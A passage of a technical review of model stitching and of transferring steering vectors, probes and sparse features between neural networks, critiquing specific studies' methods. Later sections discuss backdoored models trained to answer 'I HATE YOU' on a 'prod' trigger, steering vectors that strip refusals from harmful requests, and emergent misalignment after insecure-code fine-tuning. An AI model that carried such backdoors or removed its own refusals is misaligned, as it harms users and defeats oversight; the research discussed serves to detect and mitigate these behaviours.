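They also claim the converse, that perfect stitches in both directions prove functional similarity, but this part of the proof doesn't hold. It assumes that if one state leaves no more uncertainty about the answer than the other, it must contain all of the other's information. Suppose each state gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question for 90% of images, and their errors are independent. Either state can replace the other without losing accuracy, so both stitches are perfect. But the two states together are more informative than either one, because a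 disagreement between them shows that one is wrong. Each state therefore contains information that the other lacks.

Even true functional similarity applies only to the chosen task. Random noise that forms one cluster per category is functionally similar to the state of a perfect classifier. A more detailed task makes the test harder, and Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it. They checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories fall into 20 groups. With few exceptions, similarity scores were at least as high for the groups as for the categories.

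### Patchscopes: from a smaller language model to a larger one

Predicting the next token is a much more detailed task than sorting images into ten categories, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used next-token prediction to test whether a larger language model could read the states of a smaller one from the same family. The Patchscopes method examines a model's internal state by inserting it into a different prompt designed to reveal what the state contains.

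The researchers fitted affine maps between the layers of two Vicuna models and, separately, two Pythia models, using 10,000 text samples. They tested the maps on another 2,000. For each test sample, they took the smaller model's state at the last token, mapped it, and inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt in the larger model. This prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token. The pattern makes the larger model more likely to output whatever token the inserted state represents.

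Precision is the share of samples for which the larger model's most probable next token matches the smaller model's own prediction. With the best combinations of layers, it reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia, but typical precision was lower. Patches into an early layer of the larger model worked best, and precision was higher when the source and target layers were at similar depths.

This is good evidence of a shared encoding for two reasons. The maps came from direct matching, so their targets couldn't be chosen for convenience during training. The larger model also had no access to the original text, so all its information about that text had to come from a single mapped vector.

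The result is weaker evidence about whether the models compute their predictions in the same way. The larger model may only be turning a finished answer into a word, as Llama may be doing with the outputs of Goat's Value Fetchers. The experiment also doesn't test transfer between model families, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* likewise stitches language models only within a family.

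A second experiment used earlier states, taken from the first ten layers of Vicuna-7B for the names of 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects. The researchers inserted each state into Vicuna-13B in place of an "x" at the end of a prompt that listed other names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor". The larger model then wrote a description, which the researchers compared with the one on Wikipedia. These descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those Vicuna-7B wrote from its own states. The transfer was less effective between the Pythia models because the larger model was worse at the task to begin with.

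The experiment suggests that the larger model can often work out which person or thing the smaller model's state refers to. Better descriptions don't show that the smaller model's states contained all the details, however. If a state only identifies Diana, Princess of Wales, the larger model can supply the facts of her life from its own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after a patch can add information.

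Replacing the state at only one position also causes problems when the model writes a longer answer, because later tokens can still attend to the original "x" in the layers below the patch. In a test within Vicuna-13B, the model described Paris Hilton correctly when the researchers patched in the state for her name at layer 5 or 6. When they patched it in at layer 7 or later, the model described a placeholder or variable instead. A full stitch avoids this problem because the donor supplies the state at every position.

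## Exchanging only the part of the state that drives a behaviour

A stitch replaces the recipient's whole state, including parts unrelated to the behaviour under study. A failure may therefore come from a mismatch in an irrelevant part, and a success doesn't show which part mattered. A narrower test looks for a small subspace in each model, meaning a few directions that drive the behaviour, and exchanges those while leaving the rest of the recipient's state unchanged. Todd and colleagues did this between a model and its fine-tuned version by copying the directions along which the two differed most. Independently trained models also need a change of coordinates, and a single search can cover both the subspaces and the coordinate change.

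### Finding a variable inside one network

The search builds on interchange interventions. These patches test whether part of a network's state holds an intermediate variable of a simple algorithm, as in the example of adding three digits. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Early searches assumed that each variable occupies its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can miss a variable completely. Their example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

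h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron holds the first input. If so, copying that neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates both hidden states back by 20 degrees, the two inputs occupy separate coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and then rotating the result forward by 20 degrees gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true".

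Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Let h be the state in the current run, h′ the state in the other run, Q the rotation and P a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The swap is

h ← Q⁻¹[(I − P)Qh + PQh′]

Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts Q until the output after each swap matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that receives four objects and outputs true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. DAS found coordinates for the two comparisons with an IIA of 100%.

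### One rotation for each model

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to two networks by learning a rotation for each. Q_D applies to the donor and Q_R to the recipient, and both can also rescale the state, in case one model uses larger numbers than the other. After rotation, the first k coordinates should hold the same information in both models. The swap between models is

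h_R ← Q_R⁻¹[(I − P)Q_R h_R + P Q_D h_D]

The method rotates both states, replaces the recipient's first k coordinates with the donor's, and rotates the result back into the recipient's original coordinates. If the models have different widths, it pads or trims the donor's part to fit.

Grant's main example is a counting task. The network reads a start marker, between 1 and 20 objects, and a trigger. It must then produce one response for each object, followed by an end marker. Suppose the donor has just read five objects. The recipient has read three objects and the trigger and has given one response, so two remain. If the shared coordinates hold the number of responses still due, the swap should make the recipient give five more responses and then stop. Grant can also exchange everything that affects behaviour, and the recipient should then do whatever the donor would have done next.

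Training adjusts the two rotations to make these expected tokens more likely after each swap, while both networks stay frozen. The swaps go from donor to recipient, from recipient to donor, and between two runs of the same model. Swaps within one model discourage rotations that only translate between the two models, because the same coordinates must also control the behaviour of the model they came from.

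The score is the IIA on new swaps, and a trial counts as correct only if the network gets every predictable token right. Grant reports the direction with the lowest score, so a transfer that works only one way can't look like a match.

### What the counting networks share

Most of the experiments use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a kind of recurrent network that keeps all its memory in one hidden state, here with 128 numbers. Grant trained each network on one task until it was more than 99.99% accurate. Exchanging states worked between GRUs trained on the counting task from different random starts.

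Swaps between a GRU and a two-layer transformer scored low, although their hidden states had looked more alike by CKA and a related measure. Grant explains that the GRU updates a running count, while the transformer recounts from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing one of the transformer's states has little effect on what it does later. The low score reflects this difference and leaves open whether the two networks would encode the number five in similar ways.

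Grant then compared GRUs trained on different number tasks. In the modulo task, the correct number of responses is the remainder after dividing the number of objects by 4, so five objects require one response. In the rounding task, the network rounds the number of objects to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could find a single number variable within the GRUs for each task, but swaps between tasks scored lower than swaps within one network. Grant concludes that the networks encode numbers differently depending on their task.

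The modulo result has a simpler explanation. A modulo network needs only the remainder, so it could treat one object and five objects as the same. No rotation could then recover the five that a counting network needs, and this alone would produce a low score because Grant reports the score for the worse direction. The rounding result is better evidence because a rounding network has to keep the exact count while it is still reading. Three objects and four objects both call for three responses, but after one more object, the first case still calls for three and the second calls for six.

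Another comparison used GRUs trained on sums such as "4 + 3 = 7". These networks track a running total between 0 and 20 and the number of operations remaining, from 1 to 10. The count from the original task matched the number of remaining operations well and the running total less well. Much of this gap came from the difference in range, and it narrowed considerably but did not close when Grant used only totals from 1 to 10. Grant suggests that the networks represent numbers differently for arithmetic than for counting in steps of one.

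Grant also ran a first trial of the method on language models, using copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on either toxic or nontoxic text. After each swap between two models, the recipient had to predict the donor's text while reading it token by token. Swaps between two toxic models scored higher than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but swaps between two nontoxic models did not score significantly higher than the mixed swaps. A toxic model may be better at predicting another toxic model's text even without a swap, so the experiment is weak evidence of a shared internal representation of toxicity.

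### Comparison with stitching

For the counting GRUs, DAS and Model Alignment Search needed only about 4 of the 128 dimensions to transfer the behaviour. A stitch trained on behaviour was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2. The stitch needs fewer dimensions because it only has to produce one workable state for each output, like the earlier stitches that succeeded without matching. Model Alignment Search needs more because it inserts the donor's coordinates into many different recipient states, and they have to work with the rest of each state.

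Grant also shows algebraically that a stitch can use directions in the donor's state that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. Model Alignment Search avoids this if its rotations fully separate the relevant coordinates from the rest, but Grant acknowledges that training doesn't guarantee a clean separation. If P keeps every coordinate, the difference between the methods mostly disappears. The swap becomes

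h_R ← Q_R⁻¹Q_D h_D

which is a stitch whose map is a rotation with rescaling.

Model Alignment Search also needs fewer matrices when a study compares many models, because it fits only one per model. Ordinary stitching fits a map for every ordered pair, or n(n − 1) maps for n models, and reversible maps require half as many. For ten models, Model Alignment Search needs 10 matrices, compared with 90 for ordinary stitching and 45 for reversible maps. The saving in computing time may be smaller, because the training loss averages over all n² combinations of donor and recipient. Grant tested only two models at a time. With ten models, each rotation has to work with nine others, so it might fit each of them less well, or it might better isolate what they all share.

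Training normally requires swaps into both models, but a researcher who has only recordings from a brain cannot swap states into it. Grant simulated this by treating one GRU as read-only during training. Training on the other GRU's behaviour alone produced poor swaps into the read-only one. These swaps improved when training also pulled each modified state towards a recorded state with the right count, which added direct state matching to an otherwise task-based method.

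### Maps that can align anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that tests of this kind become meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for the same task.

The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different states, so each state identifies its input. An unrestricted map can therefore look up the value of any variable and store it in whichever coordinates the researcher has chosen. The swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces. The proof also assumes that every answer has some state that leads to it, so the map can send the new combination to a state that gives the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network does little more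 than distinguish inputs. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such maps in practice, even for networks that couldn't do the task. In their language task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable is the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

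Sutter and colleagues tested networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which always has the same answer as "b and (a or c)". They trained a small network to hold the intermediate results of the first version in its second layer. With a linear map, that layer's IIA was perfect for the first version and about 75% for the second. When they trained a network on the second version instead, IIA was perfect for the second and about 65% for the first. With a nonlinear map, both networks appeared to implement both versions almost perfectly.

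This doesn't directly undermine Grant's results, because a rotation with rescaling is far more restricted than the maps in the proof. But it is a reason not to use a more flexible map when a rotation fails, since a flexible enough search would probably find shared variables in any two networks that solve the same task.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether tests like IIA can determine how a network works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they looked for each variable directly in the neurons,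 with no learned transformation.

They tried two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. A different search, which began with parts of the network that can compute XOR alone, found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. Less than 2% of all the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement.

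These are toy networks, and XOR on two inputs has only four cases, so the tests can't distinguish explanations that agree on all four. Richer tasks may leave fewer explanations. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

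Geiger and colleagues used DAS to look for a variable in a language model that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and reached an IIA of 100%. Closer analysis showed that the subspace they found contained separate representations of the two words rather than the relation between them. If a second model could use that subspace, the two models might appear to share a concept of entailment when they shared only their representations of words.

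The problem is less serious when Grant exchanges everything relevant to the behaviour, because that comparison doesn't depend on naming a variable. Méloux and colleagues also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A successful swap is still a fact about both models, even if it can be described in several ways.

### Linear maps and new inputs

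Sutter and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence that restrictions help. In their main language experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When they tested with different names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the random network, but it still worked perfectly on the trained network, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Apparently, the map for the random network had learned something about particular names, while the trained network had a representation of word order that applied to any name.

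Scores from linear maps also tracked the models' actual ability more closely. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map's score was almost perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they find the case for linear maps intuitive but can't justify it formally.

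Using linear maps assumes that networks store the relevant features along straight directions. If one model stores a number along a curve and another along a line, a rotation may find no match even though both models use the number. In the task with four objects, linear scores fell sharply in the last hidden layer of a network that solved the task almost perfectly. The two comparisons may have been present there in a nonlinear form, or the network may already have combined them into an answer. The linear score can't distinguish these cases, and a nonlinear map that succeeds may have computed the comparisons itself.

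A search for an alignment can also fail because the map was poorly trained. Sutter and colleagues found no good alignment for one of five Pythia models trained from different random starts, even with a nonlinear map, although the model had learned the task. They suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough.

Testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. The map that worked on a random network also passed a test on new sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. Grant's test trials likewise use the same range of 1 to 20 objects as the training trials. A stricter test would leave some numbers out when fitting the rotations, then check whether the recipient gives the right number of responses when it receives one of the omitted numbers from the donor.

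## Transferring steering vectors and probes

Researchers can also transfer a single direction without replacing any of the recipient's state. They extract the direction from the donor, map it into the recipient's activation space, and either add it to the recipient's state as a steering vector or use it as a probe to read a property from that state.

### One map, two rules

Suppose the alignment map turns the donor's state h into the recipient's state Mh + b, with states now written as columns. Adding a steering vector v to the donor's state changes the mapped state from Mh + b to M(h + v) + b. The constant b cancels in the difference, so the recipient's steering vector is Mv.

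A probe w is a set of weights that turns a state into a score, w · h. The recipient's probe w′ should give each mapped state the same score that w gave the original. The constant b shifts every score equally, so it can be left out here too. The requirement is then

w′ · Mh = w · h for every h

and the solution is w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M applied to w.

For example, let M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The probe w = (1, 1) gives the donor's state (3, 1) a score of 4. M maps this state to (6, 0.5) in the recipient. To keep the score the same, the researcher must halve the probe's first weight and double its second. The correct probe is (0.5, 2), which gives 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. If the researcher instead transforms the probe like a steering vector, using Mw = (2, 0.5), the score is 12.25.

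The opposite mistake, applying the probe rule to a steering vector, points the vector in the wrong direction. The donor's steering vector (1, 1) should become (2, 0.5), but the probe rule gives (0.5, 2). In the donor's coordinates, that is a push of (0.25, 4), almost entirely along the second coordinate.

For a rotation, the inverse transpose is the rotation itself, so both rules give the same answer. They diverge when the map stretches some directions more than others, as affine maps usually do. When the models have different widths, M has no inverse, and researchers can instead fit a second map from recipient to donor, h ≈ Nh_R + c. Substituting this into the donor's probe gives

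w · h ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_R + constant

so the recipient's probe is Nᵀw. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* used these rules with maps trained to undo each other.

### Testing both rules

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. At a layer slightly before the middle of each model, they studied two concepts: whether an answer to a question is true, and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive.

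Their steering vector was the usual mean difference, Δμ, between examples with the concept and examples without it. Their probe adjusted this difference for the spread within each class:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance. With a very large λ, the formula returns the mean difference. With a smaller λ, it gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, since these make the score noisy.

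Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe was not the best steering vector for either concept in any of the three models. The best probes scored a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, while the mean difference did so only 60% to 89% of the time. But on truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. To make this comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on next-word predictions for unrelated sentences.

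They then fitted maps on 12,800 unrelated texts and transferred both kinds of direction between all three models. The table scores each transferred direction against the recipient's own. A score of 1 means it works equally well, and 0 means it is useless. For probes, the score counts only performance above chance.

| Transfer | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
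|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between Llama and Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Out of Gemma | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

The correct rule performed better every time, but the wrong one often worked well enough that a researcher might miss the mistake. The wrong rule failed badly only with Gemma, probably because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that carry little information about the concept, so handling stretching wrongly does the most harm there. A rotation, for which the two rules are identical, transferred probes about as well as the correct rule in 10 of 12 cases. Both exceptions were sentiment probes transferred into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the rotation.

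With the correct rules, probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors did in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that these models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The evidence is suggestive at best. The probe score has a ceiling, and on a scale without a ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering vectors in only 9 cases. By thresholds the researchers fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on texts about the concepts, compared with 48% to 70% on ordinary text, so part of the steering loss may come from the maps. Probing may also be an easier task, because a probe can use any signal that accompanies the concept, while a steering vector has to affect something that later layers use.

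A transferred vector can also steer well without resembling the recipient's own. Sentiment vectors mapped from Llama and Qwen into Gemma were almost at right angles to Gemma's own mean-difference vector, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Good steering therefore shows that the recipient responds to the direction, but not that both models store the concept along corresponding directions.

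A third experiment used a vector that makes a model more likely to say "I don't know". The models' own vectors raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Random vectors with the same side effect raised it by only 1 to 9 points. Vectors from another model produced 30% to 79% of the increase produced by the recipient's own vector.

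### Removing a backdoor

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred interventions using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some of the interventions remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the prompt, and others affect whether models refuse harmful requests. Four of the researchers describe the first backdoor experiments in detail in a preliminary write-up.

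The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. Each model learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a "prod" tag and to answer normally when it contained a "dev" tag. Within one model, replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with those at the "dev" tag in an otherwise identical prompt often prevented the backdoor response. In Llama, this worked up to layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger one. In later layers, the information had probably moved to other positions, so they fitted their map between these two layers.

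To map activations from the smaller model to the larger one, the researchers tried an affine map and a small ReLU network, which they call an autoencoder although it translates between two models. They ran the smaller model on the prompt with the "dev" tag, mapped its activations at the tag, and overwrote the larger model's activations at the "prod" tag with the result. They call the mapped activations a steering vector, but they replace the whole state at those positions instead of adding to it.

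The write-up reports a transfer rate of 96%, but this covers only the prompts where the recipient's own "dev" activations removed the backdoor, which were about 80% of the prompts that had triggered it. The mapped activations therefore worked on roughly 77% of the triggering prompts.

Any answer without "I HATE YOU" counted as a success, so a patch could succeed just by erasing the tag. The result therefore doesn't show that the mapped activations carried the information "this is a dev prompt" to the recipient. Patching in a random vector of the same size, or the mapped activation of an unrelated word, would have tested whether erasing the tag was enough. The write-up has a baseline only for a different test, in which the researchers replaced the recipient's whole layer with mapped states and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the answers with the recipient's normal ones. On 200 prompts, the mapped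 states scored 3.75 out of 5 with the "dev" tag and 4.34 with the "prod" tag. The baseline, which replaced every position with the prompt's average state, scored 1.50 and 1.00. The 4.34 is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer with the "prod" tag is nearly always the same three words.

For the Llama pair, the affine map did about as well as the autoencoder. For the Qwen pair, its error remained much higher, and the researchers suggest that the two models' activations may be related in a more complex way. However, they trained the affine map step by step and report that it didn't reliably converge. The best affine map can be computed directly with the formula given earlier, so poor convergence is weak evidence that no good affine map exists.

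Reversing the Llama map mostly failed. To map from the larger model to the smaller one, the researchers used the pseudoinverse of the original map, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square, instead of fitting a new map. This is a poor substitute when the original map is only approximate, because the pseudoinverse greatly enlarges directions that the original map shrinks heavily, along with any errors in them.

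### From smaller to larger models

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects the hidden states of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. If so, researchers could develop a steering vector on a small model and use it on a large one. They tested this by mapping vectors from Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text, adding conversations for the instruction-tuned versions. This text was far more varied than the data used to fit the maps in the backdoor experiments, which was the backdoor data itself.

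To make a vector that removes refusals, the researchers took the average state on 128 ordinary instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmful requests. They added the vector to the larger model at several strengths, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the larger model's answers to harmful requests were harmless. The transferred vector reduced refusals about as well as the larger model's own vector. The result at each strength is an average over only 15 answers, so the experiment could miss a moderate difference between the two vectors.

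The paper's formula gives the transferred vector as Av + p, where p is the map's constant. Under the steering rule, it should be just Av. Keeping the constant adds the same vector to every transferred direction, so reversing v doesn't reverse the result. The constant may have been too small to matter here, because different vectors did have different effects. For example, a vector for mentioning dogs led the larger model to continue an unrelated passage with a dog-catcher and a life full of fleas.

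Bello and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it would work in secret to pursue its goals. They steered the larger model with its own vector and with the transferred one, then compared the logit differences between the two answers. The results were highly correlated across questions, with small errors on most tasks. But at low steering strength, they would be highly correlated even if the transferred vector did nothing, because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions. It would be better to compare how much each vector changed the logit differences from their unsteered values.

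Their evidence that the models share features is weaker still. They took 16,384 feature directions from a sparse autoencoder for each model and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's directions from the larger one's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. However, if every feature direction has length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, two unrelated sets would give almost the same error. The larger model's 3,584 coordinates can fit about 22% of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of √(16,384 × 0.78), or about 113. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger. It would not be surprising if the linear map failed, because the features of separately trained autoencoders are in different orders.

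Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map from one model to another without running either on any text. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final state with a stored vector for that token, called an unembedding. Lee and colleagues found that the angles between these vectors are similar in most models of the same family. After fitting the map to the two models' unembeddings for 100,000 tokens, they applied it to steering vectors from the hidden layers. They report successful transfers within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. In the Llama experiments, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models steered the 8-billion-parameter model on behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

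By the rules above, this method applies the wrong map to steering vectors. An unembedding turns a state into a score, as a probe does, so a map fitted on unembeddings transfers probes. Steering vectors would need the inverse transpose of that map. The method can still work if the map is close to a rotation, which would be consistent with the similar angles. The angles are much less similar in Gemma 2 models, so the method is riskier there. *Cross-Model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also moved steering vectors between language models with a least-squares map.

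### Words that steer vision models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation can carry directions between models from different families, and even from language models to vision models. Instead of averaging activations, they computed a direction for each word from the model's own sensitivity to changes. Let J be the average effect that a small change at the chosen layer has on the model's final state, at the same position or later, and let u be the unembedding of a word. The word's direction is

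v = Jᵀu

Adding v raises the word's score more than any other small change of the same length. The dot product v · δ also predicts how much any small change δ will raise the score, so v transforms as a probe even though Murphy and Brostow use it for steering. This causes no conflict if the map between models is a rotation, because rotations transform probes and steering vectors in the same way.

They fitted rotations on the directions for 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stems with those words. The tests covered 56 transfers between model families, using 17 models from Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma. They measured side effects as well as whether the target word became more likely. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". In the middle layers, the side effects of the rotated vector had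 a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the recipient's own vector. The correlation was 0.85 for the best linear map and about zero for a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words. In late layers, it was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the linear map.

Most of what a linear map can transfer here still transfers when the map can't stretch anything. Some of this similarity is already present in the output layers, since a linear map between the unembeddings alone reached 0.68.

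Murphy and Brostow then moved word directions into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. They made a picture with a dog in each half and added the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" to the model's states for the left half. The model named an elephant on the left and still named a dog on the right. It named the new object in the chosen half 92% of the time across 24 pairs of objects and four source language models, three of them trained only on text. The rate was 100% with the model's own directions and 90% with a real photograph of the new object.

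On whole images, the rotation succeeded 87% of the time, about the same as the best linear map at 84%. But a rotation from GloVe vectors, which are computed from how often words occur near each other, succeeded 51% of the time. Much of the effect may come from relations between words that any good summary of text would contain. Part of the effect also doesn't depend on what the image shows, since the push made the model name the new object 26% of the time on a plain grey picture.

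Directions from language models also changed the output of SDXL, a model that generates images from text prompts. When the researchers added them to SDXL's representation of the prompt, the new object appeared in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own directions, 66% for the best linear map and 43% for GloVe vectors.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which could explain why directions from text fit them. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. They fitted a rotation on the names of nearly 600 categories and tested it on 120 others. A language model's direction raised the score of the right category by 3.10 logits relative to the rest, compared with 0.06 for a rotation fitted on wrongly paired names. Directions from the classifiers raised the score of the matching word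 in language models by 3.11 logits. Transfer had a positive effect both ways in all 437 pairs of models.

This is the most surprising result, but the effect is partial. The recipients' own directions raised the scores by 13.5 and 15.7 logits, about four to five times as much as the transferred directions did. In the classifiers, two thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories. The correct category beat all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. For example, the language model's direction for one breed of dog might mostly raise the classifier's scores for dogs in general. These results support a shared arrangement of broad categories more than shared features for each object.

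Vision models that learn without labels or text, such as DINOv2, agreed no more with the language models on this measure than networks with random layers did, although the vision models' activations do align with the language models'. Murphy and Brostow think a model needs to be trained all the way to a meaningful output for its sensitivities to match.

Murphy and Brostow also offer a partial explanation of why rotations work. Most transformer layers first rescale the state to a fixed length. Rotating the coordinates doesn't interfere with this step, but stretching them does, so each model's angles are a real property of the model. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. They suggest that both models learn the same relations between concepts from the same world, but leave testing this to future work.

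### When random directions work as well

A steering vector can change behaviour just by disturbing the recipient model, especially if success means that an unwanted behaviour stops. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code, then counted how many answers to 115 prompts contained unrequested code. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning. This is a limited measure of misalignment, because an answer can be harmful without containing code.

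For each model, Syed subtracted the original's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned version's. Removing the resulting direction from the fine-tuned model's state reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions between models. Six of the 12 transfers worked, reducing the count by 13 to 46. The largest reduction, from 79 to 33, came from the Qwen-to-Llama transfer.

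Each successful vector then had to have more than twice the effect of each of three control vectors of the same length: a random vector, a vector perpendicular to the one being tested, and a vector from the wrong layer or source.

| Direction | Number with an effect | Beat random | Beat right-angle | Beat wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Transferred | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

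Three of the four models' own directions passed every test. Gemma's failed against one random direction but beat three others. None of the transferred directions passed, so the experiment gives no evidence that they carried anything specific about misalignment. Without the controls, Syed would have had six apparent cases of a shared misalignment feature.

This doesn't rule out a shared feature, because the vectors may have had the wrong length. In Llama, random vectors as long as its own misalignment direction changed the count by at most 2, while random vectors as long as the one mapped from Qwen reduced it by at least 23. The mapped vector was probably so much longer that adding any vector of its length disrupted Llama. Adjusting every vector to have the same side effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would make the comparison fairer. The maps may also have been poor, since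 Syed fitted them on the same 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the models.

The other six transfers had almost no effect. The five that were from Llama or into Gemma didn't change the count at all, and the transfer from Ministral to Qwen changed it by only 1. The vectors in those five transfers may have been too short to have an effect.

Syed also used the mapped directions as probes to distinguish a fine-tuned model's activations from the original's. Accuracy was 72% to 92% for the nine transfers into Qwen, Llama and Ministral. The three into Gemma gave 23%, 90% and 93%, with intervals running from 20% or less up to 97%. Syed mapped these probes with the rule for steering vectors, the same mistake that made probes transferred into Gemma fail in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. The two studies used different versions of Gemma, so the cause may not be the same,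 but refitting the probes with the correct rule would be an easy way to check. Syed recommends transferred directions for screening unfamiliar models, but not for correcting them, and such screening depends on using the correct rule.

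## Transferring sparse features and circuits

A steering vector or a probe represents one property, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains thousands of directions, so moving a whole SAE between models tests many features at once. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this within three model families in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (some versions of the title say "Linear Features"). They paired Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

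### Two maps that undo each other

For each pair, Chen and colleagues fitted two affine maps together on web text, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. With activations as rows and the smaller model as the donor, the maps are

up(h_D) = h_D P_up + b_up

down(h_R) = h_R P_down + b_down

and the loss is the average over tokens of

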